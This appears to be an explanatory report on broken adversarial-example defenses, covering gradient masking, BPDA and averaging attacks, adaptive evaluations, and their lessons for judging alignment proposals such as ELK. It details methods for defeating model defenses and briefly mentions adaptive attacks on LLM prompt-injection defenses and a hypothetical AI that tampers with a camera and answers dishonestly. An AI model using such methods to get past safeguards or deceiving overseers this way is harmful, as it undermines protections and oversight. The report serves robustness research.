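# What broken adversarial defenses teach about judging AI alignment proposals

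## Defenses, attackers and the worst case

An alignment proposal describes a method for training or supervising an AI system so that it does what its developers intend. A defense is a change to a model or system meant to keep it behaving correctly when someone tries to make it fail. Proposals come from AI alignment research, much of which concerns what very capable systems might do without anyone wanting them to. Defenses come from adversarial machine learning, a branch of computer security. Anyone who publishes either one is claiming, more or less, that no case of a certain kind makes the system fail.

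Security researchers have made that claim many times and have mostly been wrong. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that most papers proposing defenses are quickly shown to be incorrect. Nicholas Carlini, who has broken many published defenses, later gave a talk to alignment researchers called *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. By his count, his field had produced over nine thousand papers in ten years and had made very limited progress on one small problem. He thought the alignment researchers had a harder problem and maybe less time.

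*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a toy alignment proposal. An AI system guards a diamond in a building called the SmartVault. The system predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan, and it carries out the plan whose predicted footage people would like best. Some plans tamper with the camera, so the footage looks fine even though the diamond is gone. The proposal is to train the system to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The training uses only situations simple enough for people to be confident of the right answer, in the hope that honest answers carry over to situations nobody can check. Anyone who relies on that hope is claiming that the system will never answer "yes, it's there" when its own prediction includes the theft.

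The claims in adversarial machine learning are much smaller. The standard one is that no slightly altered photograph gets the wrong label.

### The cat and the guacamole

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly and on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. In a well-known example from Carlini's talk, a model correctly labels a photograph of a tabby cat with 88% confidence. After someone changes the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, the model labels the picture guacamole with 99% confidence. Carlini says nobody has much to gain from making a model mistake a cat for guacamole. The example matters because it is so easy to produce, and because a five-year-old would label the picture correctly.

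Without a definition of "slightly", the defender's claim is either untestable or trivially false (an attacker with no limits could paint over the cat). The definition is part of the threat model, which is the statement of what an attacker knows, may change and is trying to achieve. In a very common threat model for small photographs, the attacker is trying to get any wrong label and has white-box access, meaning they can see the model's design and weights (the millions of numbers learned in training). Image files store the strength of each colour in each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change each number by at most 8, written as 8/255, which is about 3% of the full range.

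The case for giving attackers white-box access comes from Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule from cryptography that designers should assume the attacker knows how their system works. Carlini and colleagues accept relying on a small secret that is easy to replace, such as an encryption key, but think it unreasonable to expect the method itself to stay secret. They also acknowledge that the pixel limit is artificial and does not match real threats very well. They defend it on the grounds that a model that fails against such a restricted attacker will almost certainly fail against a more realistic one. Attackers have to respect the limit too. If a defender promises safety up to 8/255, an image that fools the model at 20/255 may be interesting, but it does not break the defense.

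How does anyone find the failing image? With the same tool that trains the model. In training, a program computes how a small change to each weight would alter the model's error, nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. This is gradient descent. The attacker leaves the weights alone and nudges the pixels instead. Athalye, in *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples*, gives the recipe for a cat, which comes down to repeating one line:

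$$\hat{x} \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(\hat{x} + \alpha\,\nabla_{\hat{x}} \log P(\text{guacamole} \mid \hat{x}),\; x-\epsilon,\; x+\epsilon\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original photograph, $\hat{x}$ is the altered one, and $\alpha$ sets the size of a step. The gradient term $\nabla$ gives the direction to change each pixel to make "guacamole" more probable. The method is called projected gradient descent because the clip operation then projects any pixel that has changed by more than $\epsilon$ from its original value back into the permitted range.

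Athalye ran it for 100 steps with $\epsilon$ at 2/255, a quarter of the allowance above. The tutorial prints the model's loss as it runs, and we can calculate the probabilities from that. The model gave guacamole a probability of about 1.5% at step 10, 56% at step 20, 97% at step 30, and 99% by the end.

The attack needs a usable gradient, so a defense that only hides the gradient (gradient masking) can look strong even though the model still fails on all the same images.

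### Average case and worst case

There are two different things one might mean by a model's error rate. Write $f(x)$ for the model's answer on image $x$, $y$ for the right answer, and $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ for a quantity that is 1 when the statement in the braces is true and 0 when it is false. Average-case error is the expected share of mistakes on images as they come:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,\mathbf{1}\{f(x)\neq y\}\,\big]$$

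Worst-case error lets an attacker add a change $\delta$ to each image first, choosing the most damaging one from the set $S$ of changes the threat model permits:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,\max_{\delta\in S}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)\neq y\}\,\big]$$

The two expressions differ only in the maximum inside the brackets. With the maximum, an image counts as a failure if even one permitted change makes the model misclassify it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) based their whole approach on a version of the second expression, in which the attacker tries to find the maximum and the defender picks weights that make the resulting average as small as possible.

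A model with a low average-case error can still have a high worst-case error, even when the permitted changes are this small. A toy classifier shows why. A colour photo of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, which we rescale to lie between 0 and 1. The classifier multiplies each number by either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and a constant, and outputs "cat" if the total is above zero and "dog" if it is below. Suppose it gets 95 of 100 test photos right, for an average-case accuracy of 95%, and that on those 95 the total is between 0.1 and 0.9 away from zero.

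Now the attacker moves every number by 8/255, or about 0.0314, in whichever direction pushes the total the wrong way. (This assumes that every number can move that far without going below 0 or above 1.) Each move shifts the total by only about 0.0003, but all 3,072 together shift it by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.0314, or about 0.96. That is more than 0.9, so all 95 correct answers flip. The other five were already wrong, so worst-case accuracy is 0%.

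If a coin toss decides whether each number moves up or down by the same 8/255, the moves nearly cancel. The total typically shifts by about 0.017, which almost certainly changes none of the 95 answers. Someone testing this classifier with random noise would conclude that it was robust.

Real models show much the same pattern. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard that tests every model with the same standard set of attacks. The lowest-ranked model for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, has ordinary training and no defense. It classifies 94.78% of the photos correctly, but 0.0% under attacks of size up to 8/255. On a separate RobustBench leaderboard for natural kinds of image damage, the same model scores 73.46%. The naturally damaged photos look worse to a person than the attacked ones, but nobody chose the damage to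 fool the model.

Worst-case error is also much harder to measure than average-case error. A few hundred or a few thousand samples are enough to estimate average-case error, but finding the worst case by brute force would mean checking every permitted version of each photo. Each of the 3,072 numbers in a photo can take up to 17 values within the limit, so the number of permitted versions of a single photo runs to about 3,780 digits. Nobody can check them all, and Croce and colleagues note that the exact calculation is intractable in general, and NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Random sampling is close to useless for finding rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of turning up a failure, so the tester will almost always wrongly conclude that the system never fails.

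### One success is enough

The remaining option is to search for failures with the best attack available. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs to demonstrate only one way past a defense, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. One failing image permanently refutes the claim of safety for that image, and anyone can check it by running the model. A failed attack shows only that this attack failed. A thousand failed attacks are better evidence but still not a proof, and how good that evidence is depends on how good the attacks were.

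Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model on attacked images, a method known as adversarial training, and it scored 87.3% on clean photos. The same model's accuracy fell to 56.1% against a crude one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of projected gradient descent, and 45.8% against twenty steps, as the attacker searched harder. Accuracy under any particular attack is an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy, which might be lower by an amount nobody has measured.

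*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 defended models from RobustBench and ranks MeanSparse as the most robust on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 75.28% accuracy under the standard attacks. But RobustBench also records the best result that any attack has achieved, and a different attack lowers MeanSparse to 73.10%, behind a rival at 73.71%. So even the best defended model fails on at least a quarter of the photos, under a threat model that researchers chose partly for its simplicity. The 98 models that Bunzel counts in this category average 53.44%.

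A certificate gives a lower bound on a model's robustness by proving that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's answer on a given input. But Croce and colleagues warn that certificates often understate robustness by a lot.

Without a proof that a defense works, a test of it depends heavily on how the attacker is chosen. A static test uses a fixed set of attacks chosen without regard to the defense. An adaptive attack is designed after the defense is fixed, using knowledge of how it works. For example, when Athalye rotated the finished guacamole cat picture by 22.5 degrees, it was no longer classified as guacamole. A defender might therefore propose rotating every image before classifying it, test the idea on a folder of such pictures, and report success. Athalye then ran the search again, maximising the average probability of guacamole over many rotations, with the pixel limit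 raised to 8/255. The new picture was classified as guacamole even when rotated.

Testing defenses on fixed collections of old attacks has returned with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes this as common practice and reports that adaptive attackers broke 12 well-known defenses fully or substantially. Some defenses do hold up. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker tried to extract secrets from a model and revised its strategy as it went, but a filter in ordinary program code let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. If those attacks were independent draws from a fixed pool, zero failures would put the failure rate below roughly 0.02%, with 95% confidence. The result is good evidence about how that filter performs against that attacker, but the calculation does not carry over to the next attacker, because an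 attacker who learns is not drawing from a fixed pool.

### Builders and breakers

Some alignment researchers deliberately run this kind of contest on paper. In the method that Christiano and colleagues describe, a builder proposes a way to train an AI system, and a breaker looks for a plausible case in which it would go wrong. One such case rules the proposal out, however unlikely it is. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* reported that, by this standard, every training strategy the group had thought of for problems like SmartVault had failed, though the failures "may or may not come up in practice".

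This rule is harsher than anything on the RobustBench leaderboard. Worst-case error for image models is still an average over photographs, so a defense that protects 73% of them gets credit for 73%, while the builder gets no partial credit. The breaker also offers a different kind of evidence. Anyone can run a failing image through the model, but a failure story is an argument about a system that may not exist yet. On the other hand, the image defenses failed because they worked only on the cases someone had thought to test, and a very capable AI system may be a bad place to discover the untested ones.

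So it is unclear how much of the security field's experience applies to alignment. The rest of this report covers when an alignment proposal should have to survive the worst case, when testing is enough, and how to run evaluations so that a good result is evidence that the proposal works.

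## How defenses hid their failures from attackers

A defense can beat an attack by removing the inputs on which the model fails, which makes the model robust, or by only stopping the attack from finding them. In the second case the model looks robust, but a different search method can still find those inputs.

Defenses usually hide their failures through gradient masking. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) calls it one of the most common reasons that a defense looks effective and later breaks. The term comes from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), which used it for techniques that produce a model without useful gradients. A gradient can be useless because it is close to zero, too noisy, or pointing the wrong way, but none of these affects how many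 inputs make the model fail.

Papernot and colleagues showed that defensive distillation, an early defense that seems to shrink the gradient around the training images, hid failures it had not removed. A one-step attack aimed directly at the defended model failed. They then trained an undefended substitute to imitate the defended model's answers, ran the same attack on the substitute, and gave the resulting images to the defended model, which was fooled by them.

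### A defense that rounds its input

The effect is easiest to see in one dimension. Take a model whose input $u$ is a single number between 0 and 1. It gives label B the probability

$$f(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-20(u-0.55)}}$$

and picks B if this is above one half and A if it is below, so the label flips at 0.55. The attacker starts at 0.52, which the model labels A, and may move the input by up to 0.05, to anything from 0.47 to 0.57. With no defense this is easy. The slope of $f$ at 0.52 is about 4.6, which is positive, so the attacker moves up and soon passes 0.55.

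Now the defender adds a step $g$ that rounds every input to the nearest 0.1 before the model receives it. The input 0.52 becomes 0.5, and the slope of the whole system is the product of the slopes of its two parts:

$$\frac{d}{dx}f(g(x)) = f'(g(x))\cdot g'(x) \approx 3.9\times 0 = 0$$

A tiny change to 0.52 does not change the rounded value, so the slope of $g$ there is zero. The slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps between rounded values, where it does not exist. The attack multiplies its step by zero, so it stays at 0.52 however long it runs.

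But 0.56 is within the limit, and it rounds to 0.6, where the probability of B is 73%, so the label flips to B. Rounding hasn't changed the label of any number, since those below 0.55 still get A and those above it still get B. The defended model therefore fails on exactly the same inputs as the undefended one, yet a gradient attack would make the defended model look perfectly robust and the undefended one look broken.

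To get around this, the attacker changes one of the two passes a program uses to compute a gradient. The forward pass computes the model's answer, and the backward pass goes back through the operations and multiplies their slopes. The attacker leaves the rounding in the forward pass but replaces it in the backward pass with the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a slope of 1. The estimated slope is then 3.9 × 1. This estimate is incorrect but has the right sign, and four upward steps of 0.01 take the input to 0.56.

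*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) uses a staircase function to show how CLEVER, a score that estimates robustness from gradients at randomly sampled points, can fail. The function is flat between its steps, so nearly every sampled gradient is zero and the score rates a fragile model as highly robust. Measuring robustness without running an attack does not avoid this problem if the measurement relies on the same gradients an attack would use.

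### Three ways to lose a gradient

Athalye and colleagues sorted the masking defenses they studied into three kinds, and found a way around each.

The rounding defense has what they call shattered gradients: some operation has no slope, or the wrong slope, either because the designers chose it that way or because of numerical error. Their answer is the trick just described, under the name Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Many defenses clean up an image with some step $g$ and then pass it to an ordinary classifier $f$. The cleaned image has to look much like the original or the classifier would stop working, so $g(x)\approx x$, and the attacker can use

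$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The attacker cleans the image, takes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image, and applies that gradient to the original. If the troublesome operation does not resemble the identity function, the attacker substitutes another smooth function that resembles the operation. The attacker should make this substitution only on the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues made it on both passes, the attack became many times weaker against one defense and useless against another.

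Stochastic gradients come from defenses that add randomness, for instance by resizing each image by a random amount. Each run of the model gives a different gradient, and an attacker who relies on one run mostly follows noise. The answer is to average over the random transformations $t$, as Athalye did with the rotated guacamole cat:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[f(t(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]\approx\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

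Suppose the true gradient for some pixel is 1 and the randomness adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 5. A single run gives the wrong direction about 42% of the time. Averaging 100 runs cuts the standard deviation to 0.5 and the error rate to about 2%. The designers of one random-resizing defense had measured 32.8% accuracy under their own best attack and dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack, and accuracy fell to 0%.

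Vanishing and exploding gradients affect defenses that run a long loop on each image before classifying it. The backward pass multiplies one slope for every turn of the loop. If each slope is 0.8, a hundred turns shrink the gradient by a factor of about five billion, and if each is 1.2 they enlarge it about 80 million times. The attacker can avoid the loop with a change of variable. The idea is to find a function $h$ whose outputs the loop leaves alone, and to search over $z$ instead of over pixels:

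$$x=h(z),\qquad g(h(z))=h(z),\qquad\text{so}\qquad f(g(x))=f(h(z))$$

The gradient now has to pass only through $f$ and $h$.

Defense-GAN shows how this works and where it can fall short. It uses a generator $G$, a network that turns a list of random numbers $z$ into a picture of a handwritten digit. The defense replaces each picture with the closest one the generator can produce, on the theory that attacked pictures lie outside the generator's range. Athalye and colleagues took $h=G$ and searched for a $z$ whose picture was close to the original and still fooled the classifier. They succeeded every time, with changes only about one and a half times as large as those needed to fool an undefended classifier. So the principle behind the defense is wrong. But the actual program only approximates the closest picture, and its errors changed the attackers' pictures just enough to spoil them. A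 second attack, using BPDA, worked 45% of the time.

### Nine defenses from one conference

These attacks come from a case study of defenses at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. Athalye and colleagues took the nine accepted papers that argued for white-box robustness without offering a proof, and attacked each defense under the threat model its designers had chosen. Seven of the defenses relied on masked gradients, and the attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly.

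| Defense | Gradient problem | Images | Limit on the change | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Shattered | ImageNet | 0.005 (root mean square) | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0.031 | 0% |
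| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 0.005 (root mean square) | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 15% |

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, and MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits. The limit of 0.031 is 8/255, rounded. Random guessing among CIFAR-10's ten classes would be right 10% of the time, so PixelDefend's 9% accuracy counts as a complete break.

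Nine papers is a small sample, but nobody picked them for being weak. All had passed peer review in the same year. Including local intrinsic dimensionality is slightly unfair, since it was offered as a way to study adversarial examples and not intended as a defense.

The figures for thermometer encoding and PixelDefend are also for each defense alone. Their designers proposed combining each with adversarial training, but this did not help much. Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers reported 80% accuracy with adversarial training added. Under BPDA, the combination's accuracy was 30%, lower than with adversarial training alone.

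### Why adversarial training held up

Mądry and colleagues had reported about 46% accuracy for their adversarially trained model, and Athalye and colleagues, who measured 47%, could not get it below the original claim. The method chooses the weights $\theta$ by solving

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

This is the worst-case error from the previous section, with the error replaced by a loss $L$, a continuous measure of how wrong the model is that gradient descent can optimize. For CIFAR-10, the program starts from a random point within 8/255 of each training photo and runs seven steps of projected gradient descent to try to maximize the loss. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked photo. By Danskin's theorem, if the functions are smooth enough, adjusting the weights to lower the loss on the worst-case photo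 also lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, but the loss on attacked photos still fell steadily during training.

This depends on the inner search finding a loss close to the true maximum. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at many different points, but their losses were very similar, with no outliers. An isolated point with a much higher loss could still exist, though gradient methods would have trouble finding it.

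If the inner search is weak, the same training procedure can produce gradient masking instead. A model can get a low loss on attacked images either by classifying them correctly or by changing so that the attack works badly. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found the second outcome in ImageNet models trained against a one-step attack. The loss had become so sharply curved around each image that a single gradient was a poor guide to the loss further away. A one-step attack with full access to one such model produced an error rate of 26.6%, while images made to fool a different, undefended model, without access to the defended one, produced 36.3%. Thermometer encoding lost so much of its 80% accuracy for a similar reason, since its designers had trained it against an attack weaker than BPDA.

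Adversarial training held up because its designers trained against a strong search and then tested with a stronger one. It does lower accuracy on ordinary images. The same network reaches 95.2% on clean CIFAR-10 photos without adversarial training, about eight points more than with it. Adversarial training also gives only limited protection against kinds of change that were not part of the training. Cascade adversarial training, the other defense that survived, was much weaker. Its designers had claimed 16% accuracy under attack at half the usual limit, where ordinary adversarial training keeps over 70%. They had tested it properly, so later attacks could lower that figure very little.

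Zhang and colleagues wrote that defenses tested only by experiment had all ended up broken, except those based on adversarial training. But adversarial training's average scores can still hide weak spots. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, deliberately mislabelled 1% of the training photos, choosing ones that already seemed easy to attack, and then trained the model adversarially. An ordinary attack succeeded on 36.82% of normal photos. For the planted photos whose wrong label the model had learned, a change within the same limit as that attack brought back the right label 91.10% of the time. The second figure doesn't estimate how often normal photos fail, because the auditors both chose and mislabelled the planted ones. But it does mean that a defense can have a good average score and still do very little for some group of inputs.

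### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that should make a reader suspect masked gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack that takes many steps.
- A black-box attack, which uses only the model's outputs or a substitute model, does better than a white-box attack.
- The attack still fails on some images when there is no limit on the change.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more tries, finds failing inputs that the gradient attack missed.
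- Raising the limit does not raise the attack success rate.

An attacker with more freedom or more information should not do only as well as one with less, or worse, if the search for adversarial examples is working. A white-box attacker can always ignore the model's gradient and behave like a black-box attacker, so it should succeed at least as often. If there is no limit on how much an attacker can change an image, it can replace the whole image and should always succeed.

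The rounding defense shows four of the five signs of a hidden failure. Random guesses within the 0.05 limit work a fifth of the time, because any input from 0.55 to 0.57 flips the label. Attacking a copy of the model without the rounding also works. The direct attack stays at 0.52 both with the 0.05 limit and with no limit, which accounts for two more signs. The fifth sign, a one-step attack doing better than a many-step attack, is absent because both fail.

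Signs of gradient masking can appear in models that were not built as defenses. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes image classifiers for voting data that were so confident that rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic turned their gradients to zero. On one of them, an attack's success did not rise steadily as the limit on changes to the image rose. A defense can also mask its gradients without using an operation such as rounding. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports strong masking in models whose operations are all differentiable.

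Researchers soon began to use the list in reverse, arguing that a defense with none of the five signs must be sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers that treat it as a checklist and describes a counterexample, Parametric Noise Injection. This defense adds random noise inside the network, and its designers had reported that it passes all five checks. Popovic and colleagues adversarially trained image classifiers with and without the noise on a hundred ImageNet classes, with perturbations limited to 4/255. Under ordinary projected gradient descent, the plain model scored 50.94% and the noisy one 60.60%. When the attacker averaged 25 gradients at each step, the noisy model dropped to 44.50%. The noise had made the model slightly worse, and the apparent gain of almost ten points came entirely from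 masking.

Athalye and colleagues had warned that their signs might not cover every case, so the mistake was in how others used the list, and people still make it. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) takes similar results across white-box, gradient-free and black-box attacks as a sign of real robustness. Other diagnostics exist. *Keep It Real* (2025) replaced the gradient of an image-compression defense with random noise, and the attack did about as well as before, so the real gradient probably carried little information. But *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, found no single procedure that detects masking in every setting where it occurs.

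### Tests that pass because the search failed

Gradient masking is a special case of a more general problem. Suppose a test consists of searching for a failure and passing the system if the search comes up empty. How much a pass is worth depends on $m$, the probability that the search misses a failure that exists. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{safe}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{unsafe}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{safe})}{P(\text{unsafe})}\times\frac{1}{m}$$

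One can estimate $m$ by planting failures and counting how many the search finds. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, did this for thirteen published defenses. For each test image, they kept the defended network but replaced its last layer with a new one that has two possible answers. They trained the new layer to give one answer for the image and for random points near it, and the other answer for at least one point at the edge of the permitted range, so that the edge point was a known failure. They then ran the attack that the defense's designers had used on this modified model, and required it to find at least 95% of the planted failures.

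Eleven of the thirteen original evaluations fell short. In the worst case described in detail, the attack found the planted failure only 4% of the time. With $m=0.96$ in the formula, a failed attack raises the probability that an image is safe from 50% to just 51%. If the attack found 99% of failures, the same result would raise it to 99%. Both calculations assume that the attack misses real failures about as often as planted ones, which is hard to check. The attack missed so many planted failures because a bug let part of the network change its behaviour during the attack. With the bug fixed and 75 steps instead of 20, the attack found every planted failure, and the defense's accuracy fell from a reported 60.15% to 1% or less.

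Planting failures does not catch every flawed evaluation, and two of them passed. In one, the attack worked, but the designers had set it to move away from the model's own answer instead of the right answer. As a result, when the model already had a photo wrong, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake.

Zhang and colleagues used the method on a newer defense called Ensemble Everything Everywhere, which combines noisy copies of an image at several resolutions. The original evaluation found only 60% of the planted failures, even though the defense's gradients had seemed meaningful. The evidence for this was that an attack that started from a blank image and aimed for "cat" produced cat-like features. AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks behind RobustBench, left the defense with 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues reduced that to about 11% by running more steps, averaging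 over the randomness, and building the attack images on a version of the model without the step that masked the gradient.

The first version of the attackers' report had a bug that allowed changes ten times larger than the limit. Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's designers, found it. The attackers now save the attacked images to disk and use a separate program to check each one against the limit and the original defense.

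### Four breaks of Sabre

Sabre is a defense that cleans up an image before an adversarially trained network classifies it. It appeared in 2024 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top computer security conference. Its designers reported that it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11%.

Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, noticed that some of the numbers reported for the defense Sabre could not be right. On speech recordings, its accuracy rose from 83.57% with no attack to 95.68% under twenty steps of projected gradient descent. It also kept about 92.66% accuracy when the attacker could change every pixel by half its full range, which is enough to turn any picture into the same grey square. The designers replied that Sabre removes noise from attacked and ordinary inputs alike. They accepted the grey-square argument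 in theory but said that it "does not guarantee that any attack method would find such perturbations". They were right, but the same holds for any defense that masks its gradients.

Sabre's evaluation code hid the defense's weakness from attacks. The defense's clean-up step already had a usable gradient, but the designers had wrapped the step in BPDA, a method for approximating gradients, which replaced that gradient with a worse one. When Carlini changed one line to remove the wrapper, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 fell to 0% at a perturbation size of 8/255.

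The designers then released a version that rounded each CIFAR-10 pixel to the nearest 0.1, as in the example above. They had written their own rounding function so that it would have a slope, but the slope was negative almost everywhere, so gradient descent moved away from the failing images. Carlini called it the most extreme gradient masking he had seen. This time BPDA was the right tool, and adding it raised the attack success rate to 100% on a model Carlini had trained with the designers' code. A third version rounded the inputs to eight levels and appeared to be 90% accurate under attack. Carlini deleted the rounding line while searching for failing images and put it back for the final test, and accuracy fell to 0%.

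The fourth version had no rounding. When Carlini ran the designers' own attack on it, accuracy went up to 100%. He reasoned that if following the gradient made the model more accurate, going the other way might make it less accurate. He put a minus sign in front of the step size, and accuracy dropped to 4%. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* he demonstrates what appears to be the same break, on a model that scores 92% on clean photos and about 5% after a one-character change to the attack. He does not know for certain why the gradient pointed backwards. He sent the designers the failing images so they could run the model on them, but by his account they were unwilling to check.

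## Attacks designed for the defense

Carlini broke each version of Sabre with a different attack, which he designed by working out what that version did to its input. Such attacks are called adaptive because the attacker designs them after the defense is fixed, using knowledge of how it works. Carlini and colleagues consider testing against adaptive attacks the most important part of any paper that proposes a defense. They say that running well-known attacks at their default settings isn't enough, however strong the attacks are, because researchers chose those settings while attacking older defenses. They also see no reason to test against an attacker who doesn't know the defense exists. Carlini and Wagner once did this to show that some defenses failed even against such a weak attacker, but they now discourage others from citing their paper to justify such tests.

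Many designers say they have tested their defenses adaptively, and it can be hard to tell whether they really have.

### Borderline cases

A common shortcut in testing a defense is to reuse an attack that broke an earlier one. ME-Net deletes random pixels from an image and reconstructs the image from the rest before classifying it. Its designers tested it with BPDA, an attack that had broken similar defenses, and the model kept about 35% accuracy on CIFAR-10. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) noticed that this attack did not account for the random deletion. When they averaged 40 gradients at every step, accuracy fell to 15%.

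So the designers had used an attack that was adaptive against somebody else's defense. But reusing an attack can be fine. Tramèr and colleagues ran their new attack unchanged on another version of ME-Net, which reconstructs the image with a much slower method, and reduced accuracy to 13%. They already knew that the attack could handle the random deletion of pixels, which both versions use.

Running a standard attack for longer is harder to classify. Ensemble Diversity combines several networks and trains them to differ in which wrong answers they rate as most likely. Its designers reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.01 of its full range, but their main attacks took only 10 steps. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, and accuracy fell to 26%. With 50 steps it was 20%, and with 250 it was 10%. Restarting the attack several times and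 adding another standard method reduced it to 0%.

Almost none of this required knowing how the defense works, so by the definition above it was barely adaptive. It was mostly a standard attack that someone finally ran for long enough. If an attack breaks the defense, it doesn't matter whether the attack was adaptive. But a failed attack is good evidence for the defense only if someone fitted the attack to that defense and ran it until more steps stopped helping. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps to check whether more would still help.

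When designers respond to an attack by changing the defense, as Sabre's did three times, they have made a new defense, and the attack that broke the old one is now only a static test. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that companies keep patching their language models as new attacks come out, often without reporting it. A published attack success rate may therefore describe a system that nobody can test any more. Neither that rate nor the old attack's failure against the patched system shows how robust the patched system is.

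### Thirteen defenses with better tests

Designers listened to the criticism of their tests. Almost none used adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues wanted to know whether these better-tested defenses were robust. They picked thirteen from recent proceedings of three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Each defense had to illustrate an idea clearly, and if two seemed likely to fail for the same reason, they kept only one.

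Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen defenses, most of which added no robustness. Before publishing, they sent their findings to the teams that designed the defenses, and all but one team replied and agreed that the attacks worked. The thirteen were not a random sample, so the result does not estimate how often defenses fail in general. But Tramèr and colleagues chose the defenses before attacking any of them and reported every case, so they did not leave out any that held up.

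The table gives six of the thirteen, all tested on CIFAR-10. The limit on the change is 8/255, except for Ensemble Diversity.

| Defense | Weak point of the designers' test | Accuracy in the designers' test | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | Relied on gradients that the defense had ruined | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | Kept a redundant step that made gradients unstable | 57% | under 5% |
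| Ensemble Diversity | Too few steps | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup Inference | Averaged finished attacks instead of gradients | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net | Ignored the randomness | 35% | 15% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Loss did not match the attacker's goal | 55% | 37% |

The 43.9% for Mixup Inference looks respectable until one learns that the same network scores 42.5% without the defense.

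Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques for their attacks, unlike Athalye and colleagues, who had needed techniques such as BPDA in 2018. They blame the way designers used the existing tools. Their attacks were consistently simpler than the designers'. They tried to attack the whole system from input to output, and if a defense had many parts, they looked for the one or two it depended on. When gradients were useless, they switched to methods that need only the model's outputs. No single attack would have broken all thirteen defenses, and they concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks (this was before AI agents could do such work).

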